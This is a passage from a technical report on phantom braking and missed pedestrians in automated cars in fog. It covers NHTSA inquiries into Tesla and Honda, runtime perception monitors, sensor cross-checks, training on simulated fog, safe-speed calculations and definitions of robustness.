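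NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the inquiry covered 695,000 cars. The agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and, after removing duplicates, 25,900 incidents from all sources, none of which involved a collision.

Typically, a car lost 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds, and its driver reported no vehicle ahead that could explain the braking. Many incidents happened in sunshine on fast roads with sharp-edged shadows across them. These conditions are almost the opposite of fog, and they are ordinary, so a model can brake for no apparent reason even in normal weather.

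A detector could mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Drivers feel the braking and see the road, but the software's reason for braking is in the car's records. A wrong speed limit in a digital map could lead to a similar complaint without any phantom object.

In Tesla's data, some of the behaviour coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. The switch may partly explain the behaviour, because radar that normally detects vehicles can help rule out a false detection by the camera. But the evidence is only a match in timing, and NHTSA did not name the switch as the cause.

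Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but part of the fall could have other causes. Complaints had risen around news stories, a recall and the opening of the inquiry, so they would probably have fallen anyway as the publicity faded. Some owners may also have stopped using the feature or stopped reporting braking they had come to expect.

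#### Why there were no collisions

The way drivers responded helps to explain the absence of crashes. They typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. Suppose a car slows by 24 km/h (6.7 metres per second), and the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds later and slows in the same way. The gap between them shrinks by

$$6.7 \times 1.5 \approx 10 \text{ metres},$$

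which leaves some room even if they began only one second apart at highway speed. Fog could remove much of that margin if the driver in front hesitates to override the braking because a real obstacle might be hidden ahead.

Zero collisions in 25,900 incidents also allows a rough upper limit on the risk. If the incidents were independent and the records would have included any collision, the true rate would very likely be below

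$$\frac{3}{25{,}900} \approx 0.012\%,$$

or about one collision in 8,600 reported incidents. This is a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when nothing has happened yet. It applies only to the models and the kind of braking in this inquiry. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* mentions footage of an eight-car pile-up that the news site attributes to phantom braking in a Tesla.

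NHTSA closed the case because of the low demonstrated hazard and added that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

### False emergency braking at Tesla and Honda

Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that monitors for imminent collisions even when the driver is steering. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,728 cars (Justia, *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*) because this function could activate when there was no danger.

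According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the company released a new software version to a limited group of drivers testing FSD on Saturday, 23 October. The next morning, Tesla received reports of false collision warnings and false braking. It began the recall on Monday with an over-the-air software update.

The fault came from a break in communication, not from weather or unfamiliar images. It arose when cars woke from one of two standby modes, which put an onboard chip into a low-power state, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. The break made a car's measurements of other vehicles' speeds inconsistent. Tesla reported that some real vehicles then appeared to have a negative velocity, which could trigger the emergency brake.

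These cars braked for real vehicles that they had located and labeled correctly but whose speed they had misjudged. Drivers still called this phantom braking, so a count of "phantom braking" complaints can include errors that a better detector would not fix.

Honda has faced similar complaints about its Collision Mitigation Braking System. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into 2017–2022 CR-V and 2018–2022 Accord cars to an engineering analysis. The agency had received 1,294 complaints of unexpected emergency braking, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Across all sources, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may be related to the problem.

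Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. Many of the owners said their dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. A second engineering analysis followed in January 2025, covering an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). These figures are allegations from when the two investigations opened, not findings.

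About 2.4% of the Honda complaints alleged a crash, while the Tesla inquiry identified none. The difference might reflect harder braking, since emergency brakes typically slow a car more sharply than cruise control does. It might also reflect who complained, because owners have a stronger reason to write to a regulator after being hit from behind. Either way, the Honda complaints suggest that needless braking can be dangerous.

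### Two Teslas stopped on freeways

In August 2026, Electrek linked driver assistance to two deaths from the previous autumn. In both cases, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in a freeway lane at night when a truck hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died.

The first crash happened at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, on Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (WKMG ClickOrlando, 2025), citing the highway patrol, reports that a semi-trailer truck hit the Tesla although the truck's driver tried to avoid it. The patrol did not know why the car had stopped. The second crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025, on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the weather was clear and that a Ford pickup hit the Tesla across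 its entire rear.

US carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla had reported each crash, listing the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. Tesla had blacked out the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek matched the Florida report to the crash by place, month, car model and time of day. The match is convincing, but it doesn't show why the car stopped.

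That reason is not publicly known in either case. Electrek considers phantom braking the obvious explanation in Florida but acknowledges that a medical emergency would also fit. There is some evidence against phantom braking. The cars in the phantom-braking inquiry slowed for a few seconds and didn't stop, although this was partly because their drivers pressed the accelerator, which a driver who was asleep or ill could not have done.

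In April 2026, Florida troopers found a Tesla stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 75 at about 2 a.m. with its driver asleep. The car had stopped after its alerts failed to wake her, and she later tested at nearly twice the legal alcohol limit, according to Hoodline's *Troopers Bust Sarasota Woman Snoozing In Tesla On I-75 For DUI* (2026). Hoodline is a partly AI-written local news site, so the details need some caution. If they are right, the car stopped because its driver was unresponsive, and no false perception was involved.

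The two deaths therefore can't count as evidence of phantom objects, but they show that a car stopped in a fast lane for any reason can be deadly for the person inside.

### Has fog stopped a car on the road?

In April 2023, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that five driverless Waymo cars had stopped in dense fog and blocked a street in the city. Waymo attributed the stop to the density of the fog and did not mention the cars detecting objects that weren't there. If that account is complete, the software correctly detected poor visibility and then stopped the cars in a bad place.

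In the cases above, NHTSA and the NTSB have not published any finding that a car reported fog as people, or that it stopped because it mistook fog, steam or exhaust for an obstacle. The closest recorded case is still Cornell's research car, whose software marked a plume as a person-sized object. That error did not lead to a crash.

A real case could easily go unrecognised. A driver whose car brakes in fog sees only fog ahead and cannot easily rule out a hidden person or vehicle, so the complaint would describe sudden braking in poor visibility. Only the car's internal records could show whether the software had reported two pedestrians, a stopped lorry or no object.

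In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every FSD update since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and false braking related to poor visibility. It also asked for the numbers of correct detections, false detections and misses for each update, and a description of any trade-offs between them. If Tesla has these figures and the agency publishes them, they could show how often poor visibility causes false braking and whether reducing it made the system miss more real objects. The request itself doesn't prove that such braking is common.

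### What crash and complaint records leave out

None of these counts gives a rate. Finding out whether fog makes phantom braking more common would require the number of false stops and the distance driven, both in fog and in clear weather. Regulators have some data on false stops but almost none on the distance driven in either condition.

Tesla reported 236 crashes with driver assistance for July 2026, up 75% from 135 for March, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla's record month*. If the distance driven with these systems also grew by 75%, the risk per kilometre did not change. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of such reports in the United States, Electrek found, but it probably has more driver-assistance mileage than any other carmaker. In its letter on EA26002, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode. Those figures would not show how many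 of the miles were driven in fog.

The reporting rules also leave out less serious events. Carmakers have to report a driver-assistance crash if someone was hurt or killed, or if a vehicle needed towing. A needless stop that ends in a dented bumper may leave no federal record. A near miss leaves none unless somebody complains, and if the driver overrides false braking in time, the error is less likely to be investigated.

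Complaints can miss many incidents. In the closed Tesla inquiry, the agency received 1,182 complaints, while Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, about 22 times as many. Tesla's figure is presumably also too low, since many drivers will have pressed the accelerator and told nobody.

Companies' own crash records have gaps too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting in EA26002. A carmaker may also never learn of a crash that its car caused without touching anyone, for example when the car brakes and two cars behind it collide. The agency's July 2026 letter explicitly includes such crashes.

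Redactions make it harder to determine what caused the reported crashes. By Electrek's count, Tesla redacts the same fields in 99.9% of its reports, claiming they are confidential business information. NHTSA can ask for the underlying data, but outside researchers can't check whether a car braked for a false object. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

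For these reasons, the totals for phantoms and misses can't be safely compared. The 25,900 phantom-braking incidents include every kind of report but no collisions, whereas the nine low-visibility cases are all crashes. A false stop can be recorded when it only frightens the driver, but a missed vehicle may be recorded only when the car hits it. The records therefore leave out most missed objects that caused no crash, as well as most false stops that drivers blamed on the fog.

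## Tests of monitors, training and fallback driving

Tesla's degradation detection is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during driving whether the perception model is reliable. When it detects a problem, it raises an alarm, and the car then has to slow down, stop or ask the driver to take over. To improve the model itself, engineers can train it on foggy data. They can also back it up with another sensor or a simpler detector. Several of these measures reduce phantom detections but cause more missed pedestrians, or the reverse.

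### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares the operating conditions with the limits the designers set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data before the model runs. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's internal activity or output for signs of a mistake. Many methods published as OOD detection belong in this last group.

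*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, since unusual inputs don't always cause them and familiar ones sometimes do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 frames are foggy, and a pedestrian detector makes a mistake in 50 of the foggy frames and 20 of the clear ones. A perfect fog detector used as the monitor would raise 200 alarms, catching 50 mistakes, missing 20, and rejecting 150 frames that the pedestrian detector had handled correctly.

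A monitor is also limited by what it can measure. Dario and colleagues tested a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing, and its ODD excludes fog. Their ODD monitor received only the aircraft's position and attitude, so it could not detect the artificial fog they added to the test images. They used a separate OOD monitor for that. It measures brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and rejects any image with an extreme value. Fog reduces colour saturation and removes edges, so a check like this should detect thick fog with very little computation. However, it does not test whether the runway detector still works on the image, and its false alarms add up. If each of the four checks independently rejects 1% of ordinary images, the monitor rejects 3.9% of them.

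### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the model's confidence in its top class, which Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, write as

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_c\, p(y=c \mid x).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the confidence score falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, but Hein and colleagues' tests showed how much the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Also, when an object detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so the monitor has no score to check.

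Feature distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. A common version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$M(x) = \max_c\, -\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\right).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's features, $\hat\mu_c$ is the average features of class $c$, and $\hat\Sigma$ is their covariance, which puts all the features on a common scale. An image scores zero when its features exactly match a class average. Suppose there is only one feature, with an average of 10 for pedestrians and a standard deviation of 2. An image with a value of 4 is three standard deviations away and scores −9, unless another class is closer. If fog weakens the features, as many other shifts did in the experiments of Kang, Setlur and colleagues, this score could reveal the shift even when the confidence stays high.

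Reconstruction error is the score $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, where $x$ is the original image and $\hat{x}$ is the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. An autoencoder trained only on clear scenes should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Dense fog may be an exception because a smooth grey image is easy to rebuild, so the error could be low when the camera captures the least detail.

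Ensemble disagreement compares several networks that engineers have trained separately on the same task. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied it to planning. Each of their networks estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a path $y$, given the sensor data $x$. The score is the variance of these estimates across the networks:

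$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q(y \mid x; \theta_k)\right].$$

Their method, robust imitative planning, also uses the disagreement to choose a path. Its most cautious version picks the path whose lowest score from any network is highest. Suppose three networks give one path log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −15, and another path −4, −4 and −5. A planner using only the first network would choose the first path, but the cautious planner compares −15 with −5 and chooses the second.

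Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested them on kinds of road that the town didn't have. The table gives the share of drives that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

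The gains on hills and roundabouts are large, while those on turns are within the margin of error. The researchers also took 50 crashes for each method and checked the scores from four seconds before each crash. Disagreement gave a useful warning, but the single network's own estimate did not.

The shifts were in road layout, not weather, and fog may be harder for an ensemble. Networks all trained on clear weather could default to the same prediction of an empty road when given a grey image. Dario and colleagues' 2026 classification still includes ensembles among the standard options, and the idea of comparing several models has since spread to models that describe the road in words.

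### From single alarms to a decision

A monitor's true-alarm rate is the share of bad frames on which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good frames on which it does so. A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour if the frames were independent.

Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to

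$$36{,}000 \times 0.05^3 = 4.5$$

an hour, and requiring five would cut it to about one every 89 hours. The price is delay, since five frames take half a second, or 10 metres at 72 km/h. Sensitivity also suffers, because a monitor that detects 90% of bad frames detects all of a given five only 59% of the time. False alarms also tend to persist from frame to frame, as phantoms do, so waiting removes fewer of them than this arithmetic suggests.

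Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, found a way to combine evidence with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Their method pairs a new data point with an old one, shuffles them, and has a small network guess which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance, however well it has learned. With $S_n$ correct guesses out of $n$, the method computes

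$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

Each correct guess multiplies $M_n$ by 1.46 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so if the network is only guessing at chance, the expected value of $M_n$ stays at 1. The alarm sounds when $M_n$ reaches 100, and by Doob's inequality the probability that this ever happens by chance is at most 1%. Thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, and a network that is right 80% of the time takes roughly 26 guesses.

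This 1% covers the whole run instead of each frame, so there are far fewer alarms than 1,800 an hour. In simulations of an aircraft taxiing by camera, the method detected gradually worsening conditions up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method. However, each data point is an entire episode, such as one taxi run, and Luo and colleagues say the method isn't meant for sudden events within an episode. A manufacturer could use it to learn that a fleet's autumn drives no longer resemble the summer ones, but it wouldn't warn a car entering a fog bank.

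### Checks on models that answer in words

One way to check a vision-language model (VLM) is to compare its answer with those of other models. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, had several VLMs describe the same road scene and ranked the descriptions by comparing them with one another. On nuScenes images, the method chose a description free of hallucinations 87% of the time, a 19% improvement over no filtering. It also took 51–67% less time than having the models debate. But the ranking is useful only if at least one description is right. If the models all tend to report pedestrians, their agreement is weak evidence that a pedestrian is present.

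Other systems check the plan. Chakraborty and colleagues describe Agent-Driver, in which a language model revises its planned path if following it would cause a collision with a detected object. This can prevent some bad plans, but a falsely detected pedestrian in the path would make the model revise a good one.

A model's internal activity is an attractive warning signal because reading it doesn't require a second model or repeated answers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detection methods on six open VLMs describing 5,000 everyday photographs. Five methods used internal signals and two used only output probabilities. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated object above a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%.

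The best internal method averaged 81.3%. Using only a word's position in the description gave 79.7%, because these models hallucinate more towards the end. Two of the internal methods, which measure where the model's attention goes, depended almost entirely on word position. They performed about as well when Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. When the researchers asked one model to mention small objects first, both methods fell nearly to chance.

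The blank image also helped separate two kinds of hallucination. If a model would still produce the same false word without the picture, the cause is probably its learned language patterns. Internal methods clearly beat output probabilities on these language-driven cases but had no consistent advantage on hallucinations that depended on the image. Dense fog produces a nearly blank image, so phantoms in it should mostly be language-driven, whereas a misread outline in light fog would depend on the image. Even in dense fog, the apparent advantage of internal methods may not carry over to driving, because Alpamayo R1's explanations are only a sentence or so long and word position therefore provides little information.

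Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested whether a change in Alpamayo R1's explanation could serve as an alarm that its planned path had moved beyond their limit. Their rates imply the following counts per 1,000 scenes.

| | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Paths beyond the limit, with an alarm | 138 | 284 |
| Paths beyond the limit, without an alarm | 43 | 189 |
| False alarms | 30 | 54 |

The alarm missed 24% of the large changes in light fog and 40% in heavy fog, where it is needed more. It also requires a clear image of the same moment, which a car in fog doesn't have. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this. A car that drives slowly into fog might change its explanation once and then keep repeating the wrong one, which such a check would accept.

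### Cross-checks between sensors

Comparing two sensors can remove phantoms or recover missed pedestrians, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose that in fog a camera and a lidar each detect 60% of pedestrians and each report a phantom in 2% of empty frames, and that their errors are independent. If the system requires both sensors to agree, phantoms fall to 0.04% of empty frames, but it detects only 36% of pedestrians. If it accepts a report from either sensor, it detects 84% of pedestrians, but phantoms rise to about 4% of empty frames.

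| Rule | Pedestrians detected | Empty frames with a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 60% | 2% |
| Both must agree | 36% | 0.04% |
| Either is enough | 84% | 4% |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates the phantoms but misses almost two thirds of real pedestrians. A car can use both rules, slowing gently when either sensor reports a pedestrian and braking hard only when both do. The real gain will be smaller than in the table because fog weakens cameras and lidars at the same time. Radar is a better second sensor because fog hardly affects it, but it can rule out a phantom only if it reliably detects real pedestrians.

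Comparing a lidar's echoes can also help remove false points caused by fog. Hahner and colleagues used a filter that keeps only points present in both the strongest and the last echoes. In dense fog, it raised average precision for pedestrians by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points for four of five detectors and lowered it by 0.7 points for the fifth. However, if fog returns the strongest echo and a person returns the last, the filter removes both the false point and the person's.

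#### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) backs up a learned detector with a simpler one whose abilities engineers can prove. A safety layer runs alongside the main driving software, such as Apollo. It uses Depth Clustering, an algorithm that sets aside lidar points on the ground and groups the rest into obstacles. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned detector missed, and a collision is possible, it takes corrective action. The algorithm needs only about 40 milliseconds on one processor core of a small onboard computer.

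The safety layer ignores the type of object it detects. Bansal and colleagues justify this by showing that information about which areas are occupied is enough for a car to avoid a collision. Ignoring the type would remove one cause of the Tempe crash, in which the software's prediction of the woman's path depended on its changing label for her.

To get a guarantee, they work out which obstacles the algorithm is certain to detect. In their simplified example, it detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

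$$y \ge ax + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar. With invented values of $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, it would detect anything at least 0.6 metres tall up to 50 metres away. Engineers can then calculate a speed from which the car can stop within that distance.

Fog undermines the guarantee because it weakens the echoes, so an obstacle that satisfies the inequality in clear air may return no points. The values of $a$ and $b$ would therefore have to change with the visibility, which the car would have to measure correctly.

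Fog also returns points of its own. If these form a cluster in the car's path, a purely geometric check would treat it like a solid object, because it ignores the label that could identify the cluster as mist. The safety layer might therefore brake for mist that a learned detector had correctly ignored. The design follows the "either is enough" rule, which adds obstacles and never removes them. Bansal and colleagues designed it to catch missed obstacles and injected that type of error in their simulations, so their results don't measure how often it would stop for fog.

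Ferreira and colleagues make a related objection to emergency brakes that rely on a simple laser. Stopping for everything the laser detects is too conservative, but telling pedestrians from other objects requires the kind of model that the brake was supposed to check.

### Training on fog

Hahner and colleagues also trained five detectors on clear-weather lidar recordings to which they added their simulated fog. For each training example, they randomly chose no fog or one of five fog densities, the densest of which reduced visibility to 50 metres. They then tested the detectors on 786 scenes recorded in real dense fog. The table compares the detectors' average precision at moderate difficulty when trained with and without simulated fog.

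| Detector | Cars, clear training | Cars, fog added | Pedestrians, clear training | Pedestrians, fog added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| PointRCNN | 45.0% | 48.0% | 38.4% | 43.5% |
| SECOND | 43.0% | 44.0% | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Part-A² | 38.2% | 42.8% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| PointPillars | 35.2% | 39.1% | 25.4% | 29.5% |

All five detectors improved on cars, by 2.8 percentage points on average, so simulated fog helps with real fog. But the same detectors average about 75% on cars in clear weather and 41% in dense fog without the extra training, so the training recovered only about 8% of the difference. That share is approximate because the clear and foggy test scenes also differ in other ways. On pedestrians, three detectors improved and the other two lost about one point each. The overall gain may be small because most of the loss in fog comes from echoes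 that never reach the sensor, which training can't restore.

Hahner and colleagues show one example scene in which PV-RCNN made fewer false detections at the same confidence threshold after training on fog. They did not count phantoms and missed objects separately.

Training for dense fog did little harm in clear weather, where average precision for cars changed by less than one point. In light fog, three of the five detectors improved on cars and two got slightly worse. So even a modest change in density can remove the benefit, and these tests don't show whether it extends to snow, spray or patchy mist.

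Training a driving model across many conditions can make it reliable in those conditions without making it reliable in new ones. In their paper on robust imitative planning, Filos and colleagues note that two earlier models succeeded on nearly 100% of drives in a CARLA benchmark that varied the weather and traffic. At roundabouts, which were not in the training data, the same models succeeded 20% and 8% of the time.

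Cleaning up the images takes less work than retraining the model. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters on Alpamayo R1, including blurring and JPEG compression, but none gave a statistically significant improvement. The filters reduced the largest changes in the planned path but increased the smallest ones, possibly because smoothed images also differ from the model's training data. A car that filtered every image could therefore drive worse in light mist, which it encounters most often.

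### A speed to match the view

The car needs a planned response to any alert. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify before deployment what the immediate action will be, how they will assess the alert and how they will fix its cause. The options depend on what has gone wrong. Ferreira and colleagues suggest denoising or a backup sensor for degraded images. If fog has removed the information from every sensor, neither will help, and the car has to slow down, hand over to a driver or stop.

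A safe speed is one at which the car can stop within the distance it perceives reliably. If that distance is $d$, the delay before braking is $t$ and the braking is $a$, the speed $v$ must satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d,$$

which gives

$$v \le a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right).$$

With 50 metres of reliable perception, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car can travel at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, and still stop within those 50 metres. At that speed, it travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 40 metres while braking.

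| Reliable distance | 0.5 s delay, 5 m/s² | 1.5 s delay, 5 m/s² | 0.5 s delay, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 90 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 58 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h | 41 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 20 m | 43 km/h | 31 km/h | 34 km/h |

The second column of speeds shows how much slower a car must drive if it checks for phantoms. A car that waits an extra second to confirm a pedestrian before braking must drive 14 km/h slower at 50 metres to stay equally safe. A slower car has time to wait, so lower speed is one of the few remedies that help with both phantoms and misses.

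The calculation assumes that the obstacle is standing still, and it requires an accurate estimate of how far the car can perceive. If the car can perceive only 30 metres ahead but sets its speed for 50, it will hit a pedestrian at 51 km/h despite braking as planned. The relevant distance is the one at which the car reliably detects a person in dark clothes, which may be much shorter than the distance for headlights.

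#### Slowing

Slowing early and gently is usually the safest of the three responses, but it has to begin before the thick fog. A car that slows from 108 to 72 km/h at 1 m/s² travels 250 metres as it does so. If visibility has already dropped to 50 metres, the car is moving too fast over that whole distance to stop within the range it can see. Braking harder shortens the distance but increases the risk of being hit from behind.

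Other traffic may not slow down as much. Suppose a driver at 90 km/h first sees the car 50 metres ahead through the fog, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s². If the car is moving at a steady 54 km/h, the driver closes only 25 metres of the gap before matching its speed. If the car has stopped, the driver needs 100 metres to stop and hits it at about 80 km/h.

#### Handing over

A human driver may understand the situation better than the software but has to see through the same fog. Someone who hasn't been watching the road also needs time to take over. If that takes five seconds, a car at 72 km/h travels 100 metres, twice the distance it can perceive in this example. The car therefore has to slow down before or during the handover, and it needs another plan in case nobody responds.

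Tests can make asking a human driver for help look better than it is. Filos and colleagues developed a version of their planner that asks for help when the models in its ensemble disagree, then learns from the driver's response. Its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations, but the tests used CARLA's autopilot in place of a human. Unlike a human driver, the autopilot is always alert and needs no time to work out what is happening.

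#### Stopping

Sikar and Garcez argue that a system must halt or give up control once its input has shifted beyond a measured limit. They trained a network to steer a simulated car and steadily brightened its images. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, it steered well with 40 levels added, was close to its limit with 80, and had practically stopped steering with 120. The test shows how engineers could set a limit for one network and one kind of shift. It does not account for traffic, which largely determines whether halting is safe.

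An automated car that stops is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which may be possible in a lay-by or on a wide hard shoulder but not in a live motorway lane in fog. To reach the shoulder, the car must find it and check that it is empty, using the same sensors that triggered the alarm. The five Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco's fog blocked a street, but stopping on a motorway could have been far more dangerous.

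Continuing at low speed can be better than stopping in a lane, even when the car can perceive only a very short distance ahead. With 10 metres of reliable perception, the limit is about 28 km/h. The driver coming from behind at 90 km/h would still hit the car, but at a relative speed of about 26 km/h, compared with 80 km/h if the car had stopped. If an exit or a safe shoulder is within reach, the car should take it while it can still perceive the way there.

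## How hallucination relates to robustness and to safety standards

A car that slows down in time is safer in fog, even if its detector is no better. One engineer might call that car robust, while another who looks only at the detector would not. People who work on driving systems use "robust" for at least four properties, and a system's response to two phantom pedestrians would depend on which of these it had.

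### Four meanings of robustness

Robustness most often means that a model makes about as many mistakes in fog or darkness as in clear daylight. Robustness of this kind could prevent a model from reading fog as pedestrians, provided that the measure of accuracy counts false detections. It can't prevent the error in fog thick enough to hide the scene, because no model can be as accurate there as in clear air.

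Security researchers usually mean resistance to deliberate manipulation. A classifier $f$ has this property at an image $x$ if

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

so an attacker who changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can't change the answer. A common choice of $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a person in a dark coat, fog raised the person's brightness from 0.1 to 0.68, which is more than 18 times that limit. Resistance to small attacks would therefore neither reliably prevent the fog error nor catch it. It can even protect a mistake, because a model that already reports a pedestrian in a foggy image will keep doing so when the pixels change slightly.

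A third property is the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, which many runtime monitors are designed to do. This doesn't prevent phantom detections, but it can catch the problem before the car brakes hard. The alarm usually applies to the whole image, so it is a good reason to slow down but not to delete the two pedestrians from the list of detected objects.

Finally, Nascimento and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that a whole vehicle stays safe when one of its parts fails. This kind of robustness limits the harm a hallucination can do. Engineers traditionally achieve it with duplicate parts, such as a second computer that takes over if the first one fails. But two computers that run the same network on the same image will report the same two pedestrians. The backup has to fail under different conditions, as radar does, or the planner has to respond to a doubtful detection in a way that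 is safe whether or not the person exists.

### Losing accuracy and inventing people

A detector can become much less accurate in fog without hallucinating more, and it can also hallucinate more without becoming less accurate on average. Suppose a detector has to decide for each of 1,000 frames whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, and 100 of the frames contain one. The figures below are invented.

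| Conditions | Pedestrians missed | Phantoms | Frames judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 20 | 10 | 97.0% |
| Fog, detector reports less | 60 | 2 | 93.8% |
| Fog, detector reports more | 5 | 25 | 97.0% |

In fog, the detector that reports less makes twice as many errors as in clear weather, but it almost never reports a pedestrian who isn't there. It hallucinates less, but it isn't safer, because the planner treats the 60 pedestrians the detector misses as open road. YOLOv8 showed a somewhat similar pattern of errors in FogDrive's simulated fog.

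It is better for a model to lose accuracy by abstaining than by making false statements. A model that replies "I can't tell" for 300 foggy frames and judges the other 700 correctly has made no false statements, but a benchmark that marks abstentions as wrong would score it at 70%.

In the last row, the share of correct frames is the same in fog as in clear weather, but the detector reports nonexistent pedestrians two and a half times as often. This could happen if engineers made the detector more sensitive to recover faint people. A test based only on the share of correct frames would rate this detector perfectly robust to fog. DriveBench provides a real case of steady scores hiding a problem, since some models' answers were guesses based on the question. The weak correlations that Cheng and Li found between image-recognition accuracy and hallucination also suggest that neither can be used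 to measure the other.

### What the detection threshold hides

Even for one detector in the same fog, the balance between phantoms and misses depends on the score threshold that engineers choose. The detector reports every candidate that scores above the threshold. The next table lists eight candidate detections, five of them real people, with invented scores.

| Candidate | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
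|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a pale coat | 0.91 | Found | Found | Found |
| Person under a street lamp | 0.78 | Found | Found | Found |
| Signpost | 0.72 | Phantom | Phantom | Phantom |
| Person at the kerb | 0.66 | Found | Found | Missed |
| Patch of mist | 0.55 | Phantom | Phantom | Rejected |
| Person in a dark coat | 0.48 | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Glow of a headlight | 0.35 | Phantom | Rejected | Rejected |
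| Person behind thick mist | 0.28 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Phantoms / misses** | | **3 / 1** | **2 / 2** | **1 / 3** |

The detector makes four errors at every setting, so a score that only counts errors can't distinguish a car that brakes for three imaginary people from one that overlooks three real ones. Average precision is no better, because it depends on the order of the candidates and not on the threshold. For this list it is

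$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{4}{6}+\frac{5}{8}\right) \approx 81\%.$$

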